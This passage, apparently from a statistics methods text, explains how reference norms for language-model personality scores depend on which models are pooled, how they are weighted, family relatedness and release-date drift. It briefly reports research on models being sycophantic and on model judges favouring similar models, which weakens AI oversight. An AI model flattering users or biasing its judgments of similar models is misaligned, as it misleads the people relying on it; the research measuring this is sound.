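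The researchers chose the ten proprietary models separately: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, two from Alibaba and one each from Google and xAI. Adding them makes the pool more varied, but the 56 models don't represent any single population. Open models make up 82% of the pool because of how the researchers built it, so norms from the whole pool would mostly describe models that run on a user's own hardware.

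Contreras's pool, by contrast, is varied. Its 25 models come from 17 developers, and two of the models combine the transformer with another design called Mamba. Fifteen models come from the United States, seven from China and one each from Canada, France and Israel. This variety helps show how widely models differ, or whether a finding holds across many kinds of model. The pool is less suited to estimating an average, because the researcher chose the proportions by judgment. Cohere's one model influences the norms as much as any of Anthropic's three, and nobody can say whether that is too much without first defining a target population.

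Before collecting data, Contreras also decided to exclude any model that refused more than 40% of the items or showed no variation between repeated answers on more than 60% of them. No model met either criterion. The second rule would have excluded a model that answered "4" every time, whereas Meyer and colleagues kept five models that gave the same answer to every statement because they needed them to study response bias. Keeping or dropping such models can change both the mean and the SD of a set of norms, so the published description should state the rule.

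Zhao and colleagues could include only models that other people had already run and published records for. They began this step with 129 models and dropped 49 that had enough records in fewer than two kinds of task. Their published scores have no entries for GPT-5.4 or for six of the 17 developers in Contreras's pool. OpenAI has 18 of the 78 entries. Relying on published records favors models that interest people who build and run public agent benchmarks over new or little-known models. Norms from this pool are user norms, since they come from whichever models happened to have been tested.

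None of these researchers meant to provide norms for the public. Contreras states that the claims concern self-report in general, not the ranking of particular models. The pools may serve their original purposes well and still be a poor basis for telling a buyer that a model is "unusually guarded".

All three rules also depend on which models the tester can access. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as a research preview for defensive cybersecurity, available only by invitation. The UK's AI Security Institute could test it for cheating, but someone without an invitation could not add it to a reference set. Nearly all outside testers also cannot access models that a company keeps for internal use. Norms from public models can therefore support a claim about public models, but not about all models. If a company scores an unreleased model against them, the comparison may still be useful,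 just as human norms can be useful for a test-taker who isn't human.

### One score under different pools

The MindShift benchmark shows how much the entry rule can matter for a single score. Vasiliuk and colleagues included both base and tuned models, which answered a clinical questionnaire while playing a hundred invented people. Four of the models have these anxiety scores:

| | Base | Tuned |
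|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 53 | 54 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 61 | 45 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 49 | 42 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 48 | 43 |

These are already T-scores from a larger pool. A tester can convert them to a different reference set without the raw scores, just as with T-scores based on human norms. The conversion introduces only small rounding errors.

The eight scores have a mean of 49.4 and an SD of 6.39. For the tuned version of Gemma-2 9B,

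T = 50 + 10 × (45 − 49.375)/6.39 = 43.2

The four tuned models alone have a mean of 46 and an SD of 5.48, so

T = 50 + 10 × (45 − 46)/5.48 = 48.2

The same answers from the model scored 43 in one case and 48 in the other. On MindShift's scale, 43 counts as "decreased" and 48 as "average". Tuning lowered the score in three of the four pairs of base and tuned models, so including the base models raises the mean and makes any tuned model look calmer than it does among other tuned models.

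| Tuned model | Among all eight | Among the four tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 57.2 | 64.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43.2 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 38.5 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 40.0 | 44.5 |

Someone choosing between assistants should use the second column, because base models are not among the alternatives. A researcher who wants to know how assistants differ from the models they were trained from needs base models in the comparison. It would be a mistake to call tuned Gemma-2 9B "less anxious than the average assistant" based on the first column, which includes base models.

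The eight models in this example keep the arithmetic easy to follow, but they exaggerate the effect of including base models. Tuned Gemma-2 9B has a T-score of 46.9 against all 25 models in the published table and 49.3 against the 16 tuned models alone. The difference is 2.4 points, compared with 5.0 in the example, and both scores are in the "average" band. Base models make up 36% of the 25 models and half of the eight.

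### Should every model count equally?

Once the list is final, the tester can still give some models more influence than others. With weights w that add up to 1,

weighted mean = sum of (w × score)

weighted SD = √(sum of w × (score − weighted mean)²)

The three studies above weighted all models equally. Equal weighting suits questions about the models themselves, but it lets a company increase its influence on the norms by releasing more versions.

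Weighting by family removes that advantage. If each developer in Zhao and colleagues' table counts equally and its models share its weight, OpenAI's share falls from 23% to 9%. The mean on the planful factor rises only from 0 to 0.17, even though OpenAI's models average −1.04, and the SD falls from 1 to 0.89. GPT-5.6 Sol's T-score falls from 58.6 to 57.7, a far smaller change than choosing a different target population produces.

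Weighting by family would also distort the mean, because Xiaomi's single model in the table would count as much as OpenAI's 18 combined. The result would depend on whether "family" means a developer, a base model or a training recipe. Weighting changes which models the mean describes, but the loss of precision from related models needs a separate correction.

Weighting by usage makes the norms describe what people encounter. In the earlier pool of ten invented models, Larch scored 3.9 for caution, with a T-score of 43.2 and a percentile rank of 25. If the least cautious model, which scored 3.6, handles half of all conversations and the other nine share the rest equally, the weighted mean is 3.88 and the weighted SD is 0.32. Larch's T-score then rises to about 51 and its percentile rank to 58. Larch is less cautious than most models in the pool, but most conversations are with models less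 cautious than Larch.

A tester who wants such norms has to decide what to count. An agent that writes thousands of lines of code for one programmer would get a large weight if the tester counted text and a tiny one if the tester counted people. Usage can also change quickly without any change in the models. The norms become sensitive to errors in the most popular models' scores. If the tester's score for the dominant model in the example is too low by 0.1, the weighted mean is too low by 0.05, compared with 0.01 under equal weights.

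### How small can a pool be?

A narrow target population often leaves only a few models, and standardized scores behave oddly in small pools. If the tester calculates the SD in the usual way, by dividing by n − 1, no model in a pool of n can have a z-score above

(n − 1)/√n

The extreme case is a pool of n models in which one scores d and all the others score 0. The mean is d/n, so the odd model is d(n − 1)/n above it. The SD is d/√n, which gives the odd model a z-score of (n − 1)/√n. This z-score doesn't depend on d, because moving the model further out increases the SD in the same proportion.

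| Models in the pool | Highest possible z-score | Highest possible T-score | Highest possible percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 65.0 | 87.5 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 67.9 | 90 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 70.4 | 91.7 |
| 10 | 2.85 | 78.5 | 95 |
| 25 | 4.80 | 98.0 | 98 |

In a pool of five models, none can score above T = 70, the point at which MindShift calls a score "high", or below T = 30. A report that a pool of five had no extreme scores would therefore be true whichever models were in it.

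Tuned Gemma 7B's T-score among the four tuned models was 64.6, close to the maximum of 65.0. Leaving a model out of its own norms removes this limit but can produce an extreme score. The other three tuned models scored 45, 42 and 43, with an SD of only 1.53, so Gemma 7B's T-score against them is about 120. Neither 65 nor 120 usefully describes a model that scored 54 in the original, much larger pool.

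A few models give a very poor estimate of the spread. If five unrelated models come from a normally distributed population, the 95% confidence interval for the population's SD runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the SD of the five. With 25 models, it runs from 0.8 to 1.4 times the sample SD. The mean is uncertain too, with a standard error of 45% of an SD for five models and 20% for 25. Even if these estimates were precise, the outer bands could be empty. In a normal distribution, only about one model in 44 scores above T = 70, so a pool of 25 will often have none.

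These errors come from generalizing a sample to a larger population. They don't arise if the target population has only five members, such as the five models a hospital is allowed to buy, and the tester has tested them all. The mean and SD are then exact for that population, apart from errors in measuring each model. The tester would divide by n instead of n − 1, which raises the maximum T-score to 70, so a "high" score remains impossible. For so few models, a list of the five raw scores is more useful, since the hospital can see the order and the gaps and check each score against a fixed limit.

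## Models that are related to one another

The confidence intervals for small pools assume that the models are unrelated, but most real pools include some related ones. If two models share a developer or a base model, one model's score helps predict the other's, so the second model adds less information than an unrelated one would. As a result, a pool of 25 models may estimate the average no more precisely than a pool of 15, or even three, unrelated models.

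### Where the resemblance comes from

Models' scores can be alike because of how developers made the models or because of how a tester measured them.

| Source of resemblance | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared weights | OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, both tuned from Mistral 7B |
| Shared pretraining data | OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW-1B, each trained on a version of the Common Crawl web archive |
| Training on another model's outputs | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on text from its own R1 |
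| Similar post-training | assistants that different companies trained to be helpful and polite |
| A shared judge | any two models whose responses the same language model rated |

The examples of shared weights and shared data come from *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024). Models from different developers can also be related. Different teams built OpenChat and Zephyr from the same weights, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has one parent from Alibaba and another from DeepSeek. Contreras grouped models into families by developer, which is easy to check but misses such cases.

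A shared judge makes the ratings alike even if the models are not. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine language models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Much of this was deserved, because the similar models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 with accuracy held constant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

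These judges were marking right and wrong answers, but a judge of friendliness or caution could have the same bias. Rating every model 0.3 points too high would leave the z-scores unchanged, but favoring models similar to the judge would raise those models' z-scores and lower the other models'. Contreras didn't let judges rate their own developer's models, which prevents the most obvious favoritism, but Goel and colleagues found that judges also favored similar models from other developers.

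### Family trees from a model's output

Yax and colleagues inferred how models are related from their output alone, using a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene occurs in them. Yax and colleagues treated each model as a population, the opening words of a text as a gene, and the possible continuations as its variants. They chose 128 openings from mathematical or programming texts, sampled 32 continuations of each, and compared the first four characters of the continuations.

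If p and q are the shares of two models' continuations that begin in a particular way, the similarity is

S = sum of (p × q) / √(sum of p² × sum of q²)

where the sums run over all openings and all continuations. The distance used to draw the tree is −log S. Suppose there is only one opening, which Larch continues with "subtract" 60% of the time and "divide" 40% of the time, while Alder does so 30% and 70% of the time. Then S = 0.46/√(0.52 × 0.58) = 0.84. Two models with the same probabilities would have a similarity of 1, and two that never gave the same continuation would have a similarity of 0.

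The method correctly reconstructed the relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B, whose origins their makers had published. With programming texts instead of mathematical ones, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. Yax and colleagues then applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models, all from 2024 or earlier, and most of them grouped into their known families. OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW-1B were mixed together, which fits their shared web data. The researchers had to analyze most of the closed models separately because chat services add hidden text to a prompt, which changes the text that the model continues.

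### Shared mistakes

Models also tend to make the same mistakes, even if they have no known connection. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered incorrectly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

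Shared developers and architectures explain some of this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On the smaller one, sharing a company added only 2 points. Accuracy had a much larger effect there, with the regression predicting 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A tester who relied on developers' names would have counted them as two independent models.

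Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They compared models only with models from other developers, and their similarity measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason. The questions that accurate models still get wrong might have one especially tempting wrong answer, but mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

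Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models by how well a compression program could shorten their responses when it processed them together. Responses with similar phrasing compress well together. The least similar pairs of models had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). Comparing models' text can therefore reveal connections that are not apparent from company names.

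In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 529 problems that require a rough numerical estimate. The models' errors were strongly correlated, but related models' errors were not detectably more correlated than those of unrelated models.

The most striking estimate of how much models overlap comes from Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, which covers 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images. Their records of right and wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Bugaud summarizes the correlations with the participation ratio:

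participation ratio = N² / (sum of all squared correlations, including each model's 1 with itself)

This equals N if the N models are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. For the 17 models it was 2.86.

### Agreement on answers and correlation between traits

It would be a mistake to conclude that a personality pool of 17 models also contains fewer than three independent ones. Correlations between answers are calculated across questions, and they are high whenever the models find the same questions hard. Norms depend on something else, namely whether related models' trait scores tend to lie on the same side of the average. Three invented models that rate four statements show how far apart the two can be:

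| Statement | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Trait score (average) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Ash's and Birch's ratings have a correlation of 1 across the statements, but their trait scores differ by one point. Ash and Cedar have identical trait scores, even though their ratings have a correlation of −1.

There is less evidence about trait scores themselves, but it suggests that models in some families are much more alike than models in others. Among the nine models that Shao and colleagues tested on 20 traits, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same profile, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite clearly differed from each other. Some pairs of one Chinese and one non-Chinese model were more alike than pairs from within either group.

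In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) also found that the Claude models scored close together. Eighteen models from six organizations filled in blanks in short passages, and the options for one blank in each passage ranged from one end of a trait to the other. On the four traits with published scores for individual models, Anthropic's three models differed by at most 0.22 points on a five-point scale. Meta's three differed by 0.51 to 1.19 points, mainly because of the small Llama 3.1 8B.

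Bosnjakovic compared the spread of the organizations' averages with the typical spread of models within an organization. The ratio of the two standard deviations ranged from 0.84 for false balance (treating a one-sided question as evenly balanced) to 2.09 for moral sycophancy. With three models per organization, a ratio R converts to a within-family correlation as follows:

family variance / model variance = R² − 1/3

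correlation = family variance / (family variance + model variance)

This gives correlations of roughly 0.3 for false balance and 0.8 for moral sycophancy. Both estimates are very uncertain because they are based on five or six organizations.

The z-scores that Contreras published allow a similar estimate for self-reports. Z-scores have a variance of 1 across the whole pool. If related models were no more alike than others, the variance within families would also be about 1. Subtracting the within-family variance from 1 therefore gives an approximate within-family correlation. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have more than one model in the pool, so these estimates use 12 models.

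| Trait | Variance within families | Within-family correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Guardedness | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Boldness | 1.16 | none |
| Verbosity | 1.79 | none |

For responsiveness, the three Claude models again score almost the same (between 1.48 and 1.69), but Google's models range from −1.79 to 0.95. Verbosity shows no family resemblance only because GPT-5.4 Nano is so far from the other OpenAI models. Without Nano, the estimate of family resemblance is about 0.34.

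The resemblance can also depend on how the tester measures the trait. The family resemblance in guardedness found in the models' self-reports disappears when people rate the models' responses, where the within-family variance is 1.14. Noise in the ratings may hide some of the resemblance, but it is also possible that related models have learned to describe themselves alike without behaving alike.

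### How many models is a pool worth?

The effective sample size is the number of unrelated models that would estimate the average as precisely as the actual pool does. For N models whose scores each have variance σ²,

variance of the average = σ² × (N + 2 × sum of the correlations between pairs) / N²

With unrelated models the correlations are zero, which leaves the familiar σ²/N. Setting the full expression equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives

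effective sample size = N² / (N + 2 × sum of the correlations between pairs)

Contreras's pool has families of four, three, three and two models, plus 13 models with no relatives in the pool. The families contain 6 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 13 related pairs, out of 300 pairs in total. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 within families and zero between them. The effective sample size is then

25² / (25 + 2 × 13 × 0.6) = 625/40.6 = 15.4

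If models from different families also have a correlation of 0.3, the other 287 pairs count too:

25² / (25 + 2 × (13 × 0.6 + 287 × 0.3)) = 625/212.8 = 2.9

| Correlation within families | Correlation between families | Effective sample size | Standard error of the average, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 15.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.58 |

The weak correlation between families reduces the effective number of independent models far more than the strong correlation within them, because it affects many more pairs. Adding models barely raises that number. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which can't exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, a thousand models would count as only about 3.3 independent ones.

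The value of 0.6 is an assumption, and the estimates for the five traits suggest that no single value fits them all. The estimate for deference, 0.79, would give an effective sample size of about 14, and the estimate for responsiveness, 0.15, would give about 22. Effective sample size also differs from Bugaud's participation ratio, which squares the correlations and so gives less weight to moderate ones. The effective sample size formula gives about 1.7 models when applied to Bugaud's average correlations, compared with a participation ratio of 2.86.

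### What all the models share

An effective sample size of 2.9 sounds fatal for model norms, but it applies only to some of their uses. A model's score can be split into three parts:

score = part shared by all models + part shared by the family + the model's own part

If the total variance is 1, correlations of 0.6 within a family and 0.3 between families correspond to variances of 0.3 for the part all models share, 0.3 for the family part and 0.4 for the model's own part. The shared part might come from web text that every developer uses, or from the common practice of training assistants to be agreeable.

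Suppose this shared part raises every caution score in the pool of ten invented models by 0.4. Without it, Larch would score 3.5 instead of 3.9, and the pool's mean would be 3.7 instead of 4.1. Larch is 0.2 below the mean either way, so its z-score is still −0.68. But against the invented adults, who have a mean of 3.4 and an SD of 0.6, its z-score would be 0.17 instead of 0.83. Larch would also only just meet the company's cutoff of 3.5.

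When comparing models with one another, the tester can leave out the shared variance. The remaining variance is 0.7, of which the family part is 0.3, so the within-family correlation is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Contreras's pool is then equivalent to about 17 independent models, which is enough for a rough scale.

The figure of 2.9 matters when generalizing beyond models that have the same shared part. A finding that today's models describe themselves as more cautious than people do may be sound for those models, but as a claim about language models in general it rests on one draw of the shared part, however many models the tester includes. The tester can't estimate the size of that part from the pool either, because it is the same for every model and so produces no differences between them. The correlation of 0.3 between families is therefore a guess that can't be checked by analyzing a single pool.

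Fortuna and Bertalanič found a clear shared bias in models' numerical estimates. In their main experiment, all 15 models overestimated on average. If their biases had been independent, averaging the models' estimates would have reduced the bias by a factor of 3.87 (the square root of 15), but it did not reduce it at all.

### Does a complete list need independent models?

A tester who has tested every model in the target population, such as the hospital's five permitted models, can object that effective sample size is irrelevant. The list is then a census, so its average has no sampling error even if some of the models are related.

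Bosnjakovic makes a version of this argument, treating the 18 models as the line-ups that organizations have deployed, not as a random sample. Bosnjakovic means the conclusions to extend to more test items of the same kind, but not to untested models. However, the line-ups are incomplete, since Anthropic's three models don't include Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Contreras tested in March 2026. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), in which seven providers' models scored the same texts, instead treats its models as draws from a wider population of possible models.

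The census argument is correct for statements about the list. If Larch ranks eighth of ten, its rank, z-score and percentile rank are the same whether or not the other nine models are related. The tester still has to allow for errors in measuring each model. Bosnjakovic also warns that the study's p-values are too low, because the analysis assumes that each organization's several hundred answers are independent, although they came from only three or four models.

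The argument doesn't cover claims about why the scores differ or whether a pattern will hold elsewhere. Responsiveness and boldness have a correlation of −0.63 across the 25 models in Contreras's pool, but this doesn't show that making a model more responsive will make it less bold. The three Claude models all score high on responsiveness and low on boldness, so one company's training choices may account for part of the correlation.

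The same limit applies to factor structure, meaning which statements group together as one trait. A factor analysis of a complete list of models describes those models exactly, but using the factors to score a new model assumes that the same statements group together in that model too. If they grouped together mainly because of one family of models, the new model's score may not mean much.

Bosnjakovic's main finding is also a pattern, in which five organizations came in a similar order across 14 undesirable traits. On average, Anthropic's models showed these traits the least and Meta's showed them the most. The test of this similarity gives a p-value of 0.000006, but it treats the 14 traits as independent evidence, even though five are kinds of sycophancy and two are the same trait measured with the scale reversed. Related traits, like related models, can make the evidence for a pattern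 look stronger than it is.

### Correcting for families

The simplest correction gives less weight to models with relatives in the pool. Under the assumption of 0.6 within families and zero between them, the most precise average gives a family of n models a combined weight of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.6)

where a model without relatives has a weight of 1. OpenAI's four models together would get a weight of 1.43 instead of 4. This raises the effective sample size of Contreras's pool from 15.4 to 18.4, and giving every family the same weight does almost as well, at 18.1. But if there is also a correlation of 0.3 between families, equal family weights raise it only from 2.94 to 2.96. Weights can stop one developer from dominating the norms, but they can't remove what the developers have in common. They also change which population the average describes.

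Bugaud tested a correction of this kind on the image questions by giving each family, rather than each model, one vote. On the 2.5% of questions where the best model was right but the weighted majority was wrong, accuracy rose from 0% to 26%. On the much larger group of easy questions, it fell by 1.5 points. Votes from more accurate families counted for more, but giving each family one vote can still give weak families more influence than they had before. Counting each family once in norms involves a similar trade-off, because one unusual model without relatives can have as much influence as four typical models from one developer.

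A family random effect lets the tester estimate the within-family correlation instead of assuming it. The statistical model gives each family a deviation from the overall average and each language model a further deviation from its family's average. The sizes of these two kinds of deviation determine how much weight related models get. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends such multilevel models for related observations, along with standard errors that account for clustering. Researchers should also report the number of clusters and how strongly members of the same cluster resemble each other.

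This method needs many families with at least two members, which existing pools rarely have. Contreras's pool has only four such families, so the estimates for its five traits are rough. Lin advises corrected methods when there are few clusters, because the usual methods can understate uncertainty.

Another option is to repeat the analysis thousands of times, each time drawing whole families of models at random, with replacement. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on which families were in the pool. Tieman and Markou used the same principle to compare pairs of models. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the pairs are not separate pieces of evidence. They therefore resampled the models and rebuilt the pairs each time, instead of resampling the pairs directly.

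Biologists use phylogenetic methods to compare species with a common ancestor. Applied to models, these methods would account for how closely two models are related, rather than only whether they belong to the same family. A tester could use the similarities from Yax and colleagues' method as a first guess at the correlations between models' scores. OpenChat and Zephyr would then count as close relatives even though they have different makers. The tester would also have to estimate how strongly relatedness predicts similarity in the trait being measured, because two models can use similar wording for mathematics and still differ in caution.

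Some evidence suggests that models close together on the tree have similar abilities. Yax and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from the similarities, testing each prediction on a family they had left out, and the correlation with the true scores averaged 0.68. It is less clear whether closely related models also have similar personalities. In Contreras's pool, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 come from three developers but have nearly the same self-reported profile, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Each profile has only five traits, though, so high correlations can easily arise by chance.

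Leaving out one family at a time requires no assumption about correlations. Contreras repeated the factor analysis 17 times, dropping a different developer each time, and compared the new factors with the original ones. In a factor analysis, each statement has a loading, a number that expresses how strongly it is tied to the factor. Tucker's congruence compares the loadings a and b from two analyses:

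congruence = sum of (a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

This is the same calculation as the similarity between two models in *PhyloLM*, with loadings in place of probabilities. Researchers usually treat two factors as equivalent if their congruence is at least 0.95. When Contreras dropped any of 11 developers, each with one model, all five factors stayed above that level. The other six cases were these:

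| Developer left out | Models left out | Factor that changed most | Its congruence | Statements that stayed with their factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | verbosity | 0.611 | 90% |
| Anthropic | 3 | guardedness | 0.806 | 94% |
| Google | 3 | boldness | 0.839 | 94% |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | boldness | 0.867 | 96% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | guardedness | 0.913 | 98% |
| Microsoft | 1 | guardedness | 0.915 | 98% |

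Without OpenAI's models, the verbosity factor changes beyond recognition, although most statements stay in the same factor. This may be due to GPT-5.4 Nano alone, which has a z-score of −3.72 for verbosity, while OpenAI's other three models score between 0.31 and 0.36. Leaving out only Nano would show whether the factor depends on OpenAI's models as a group or on one outlier. The guardedness factor depends partly on Anthropic's models, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 have the two lowest scores in the pool.

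The other conclusions were more robust. Leaving out any one developer's models did not change Contreras's finding that models' self-reports barely correlate with people's ratings of their behavior.

A tester can check norms in the same way. Leaving the three Claude models out of the guardedness norms, while keeping the scoring key the same, raises the mean by 0.24 of the original SD and lowers the SD by 26%. Llama 4 Maverick's T-score then drops from 46.8 to 42.4, although the model has not changed. A published score could include the range of values it takes when each family is left out in turn.

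Dropping several models also makes the pool smaller, which can change the factors even if the models are unrelated. To separate the two effects, a tester could compare the result of dropping OpenAI's four models with the results of dropping four models from four different developers. Neither test can detect a resemblance shared by the whole pool. If most of the remaining models had been trained on text generated by OpenAI's models, OpenAI's influence would remain in the pool after its own models were dropped.

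## How scores and ranks move as new models arrive

Leaving the Claude models out of the norms lowered Llama 4 Maverick's T-score for guardedness by 4.4 points, although Maverick had not changed. An unchanged model's score can also shift over time, because the reference group changes as developers release new models and withdraw old ones.

### Four reasons for a changed standing

A model's T-score or rank can change when new models enter the reference set, old ones leave it, the developer changes the model behind the name, or the tester changes the instrument or the judge. Only the developer's change alters the model itself. The table applies each change separately to Larch, starting each time from the original ten invented models.

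| What happens | Larch's raw score | T-score | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 43.2 | 25 |
| Two models enter, with scores of 4.5 and 4.7 | 3.9 | 41.5 | 21 |
| The models with scores of 3.6 and 3.8 leave | 3.9 | 36.8 | 6 |
| An update makes Larch more cautious | 4.1 | 49.3 | 45 |
| A reworded questionnaire lowers Larch's score but no other | 3.7 | 38.0 | 15 |

The withdrawals lowered Larch's standing more than the new arrivals did. They removed the only two models below it and reduced the SD from 0.29 to 0.23, which makes every remaining gap larger in SD units.

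If the raw score hasn't changed, the cause must be the pool. Otherwise, either the model or the test may have changed, and Larch's scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) also distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider delivers the same model differently under the same name, from "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes the model. A removal can be temporary. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained about losing GPT-4o, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers. A reference set limited to models currently on offer would have had to drop GPT-4o and then restore it.

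### Traits that vary with release date

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that the population of models is itself changing. They correlated models' scores on their six factors, which were derived from records of agents' work, with the models' release dates. Newer models were more planful, but less deliberate, less talkative, less responsible and less energetic. "Responsible" here refers to using words such as "we" and "please", not to careful conduct.

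A different mix of developers could produce such correlations even if no developer's models had changed. The published scores allow a rough check, because nine of the eleven developers have successive versions in the table. The last two columns below compare each developer's earliest and highest-numbered versions, using the largest Llama 3.1 model and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

| Factor | Correlation with release date | Developers whose score rose | Developers whose score fell |
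|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | 0.42 | 7 | 2 |
| Deliberate | −0.24 | 4 | 4 |
| Talkative | −0.36 | 3 | 6 |
| Responsible | −0.68 | 0 | 9 |
| Energetic | −0.53 | 0 | 8 |
| Absolutist | −0.06 (not significant) | 2 | 7 |

The falls in the responsible and energetic scores therefore don't depend on which developers joined the pool. The evidence for the deliberate score is much weaker. Its p-value is about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for testing six factors, and the developers split evenly. That p-value is also probably too low, because many of the models are related.

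Some trends are not steady, so a straight line through the scores would predict the next release poorly. Six early models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek V2.5 and three Llama models) score above 2 on talkative, and no other model scores above 1.06. The latest models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu write in fuller sentences than each company's models from the middle of the period. OpenAI's scores on planful fell from 0.73 for GPT-4o to −2.65 for GPT-5.1, then rose to 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

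A second rival explanation is that older models did different tasks in different harnesses from newer ones. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for tasks and harnesses, which removes the simplest version of this problem. But if an old harness drew chatty replies only from the models of its time, part of its effect would remain in those models' scores. They also ran checks that left out one kind of task at a time, but these tested the factors, not the correlations with release date. A stronger test would compare old and new models on the same tasks in the same harness.

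Drift in the judge's labeling is a less likely explanation for the largest trends. The responsible and energetic factors come from a program that counts words using the same word lists for every model. Drift could more easily affect the planful and deliberate factors, because they rely on GPT-OSS-120B's labels, which agreed only weakly with a person's.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards terse, planned execution over the conversational style of earlier models. This fits their finding that more planful models succeeded more often, but the researchers did not compare models with and without such training, so their explanation is still a guess.

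### What the trend does to an older model

Suppose a trait changes with release date along a straight line, with the same scatter throughout. A model that was average when it appeared has a T-score of 50 against its contemporaries. Against models released one standard deviation later, its T-score is

T = 50 − 10r/√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation with release date. This gives 45.4 for planful (r = 0.42) and 59.3 for responsible (r = −0.68). The model has become less planful and more "responsible" without any change in what it does.

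The published scores show the same effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is in neither the earliest nor the latest set of nine models compared above.

| Factor | T-score against the earliest nine | Percentile rank | T-score against the latest nine | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | 43.6 | 44 | 37.6 | 11 |
| Responsible | 44.7 | 39 | 59.9 | 89 |
| Energetic | 55.0 | 56 | 67.3 | 89 |

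Sonnet 4.5 goes from slightly below average to well above average on "responsible", even though the work records being scored are exactly the same. Someone who saw only the two T-scores might conclude that Anthropic had made the model friendlier.

### Sycophancy across three generations of Gemini

A trait can also move in one direction and then back. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models from three generations for sycophancy. The 350 prompts, most of them written by a language model, fell into seven categories, such as false premises, claims of authority and demands for praise. Each model answered them under three conditions: with no extra instructions, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer procedure for checking claims. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored the 8,830 responses from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

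| Average sycophancy | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, no extra instructions | 1.90 | 2.64 | 2.01 |
| All models, all conditions | 1.43 | 1.83 | 1.48 |
| Flash only, all conditions | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.53 |
| Flash only, demands for praise, no extra instructions | 2.77 | 3.66 | 2.64 |

Keough collected all the responses between late October 2025 and January 1, 2026, so the older and newer generations were tested over the same period. Their line-ups differ, though, because only the two later generations include a Pro model. The Flash rows avoid this problem because they cover a single product line. Across all conditions, Flash rose by 0.28 between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, while the generation average rose by 0.40, so the change in line-up explains some of the increase but not most of it.

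The unchanged Gemini 2.0 Flash would have looked unusually low in sycophancy against a reference set of Gemini 2.5 models, but ordinary again against Gemini 3.0 models. Pro and Flash also switched order between generations, so a buyer can't assume that one is always more sycophantic than the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than 2.5 Flash (1.94 against 1.71), but the Gemini 3.0 Pro models were slightly less sycophantic than 3.0 Flash (1.46 against 1.53).

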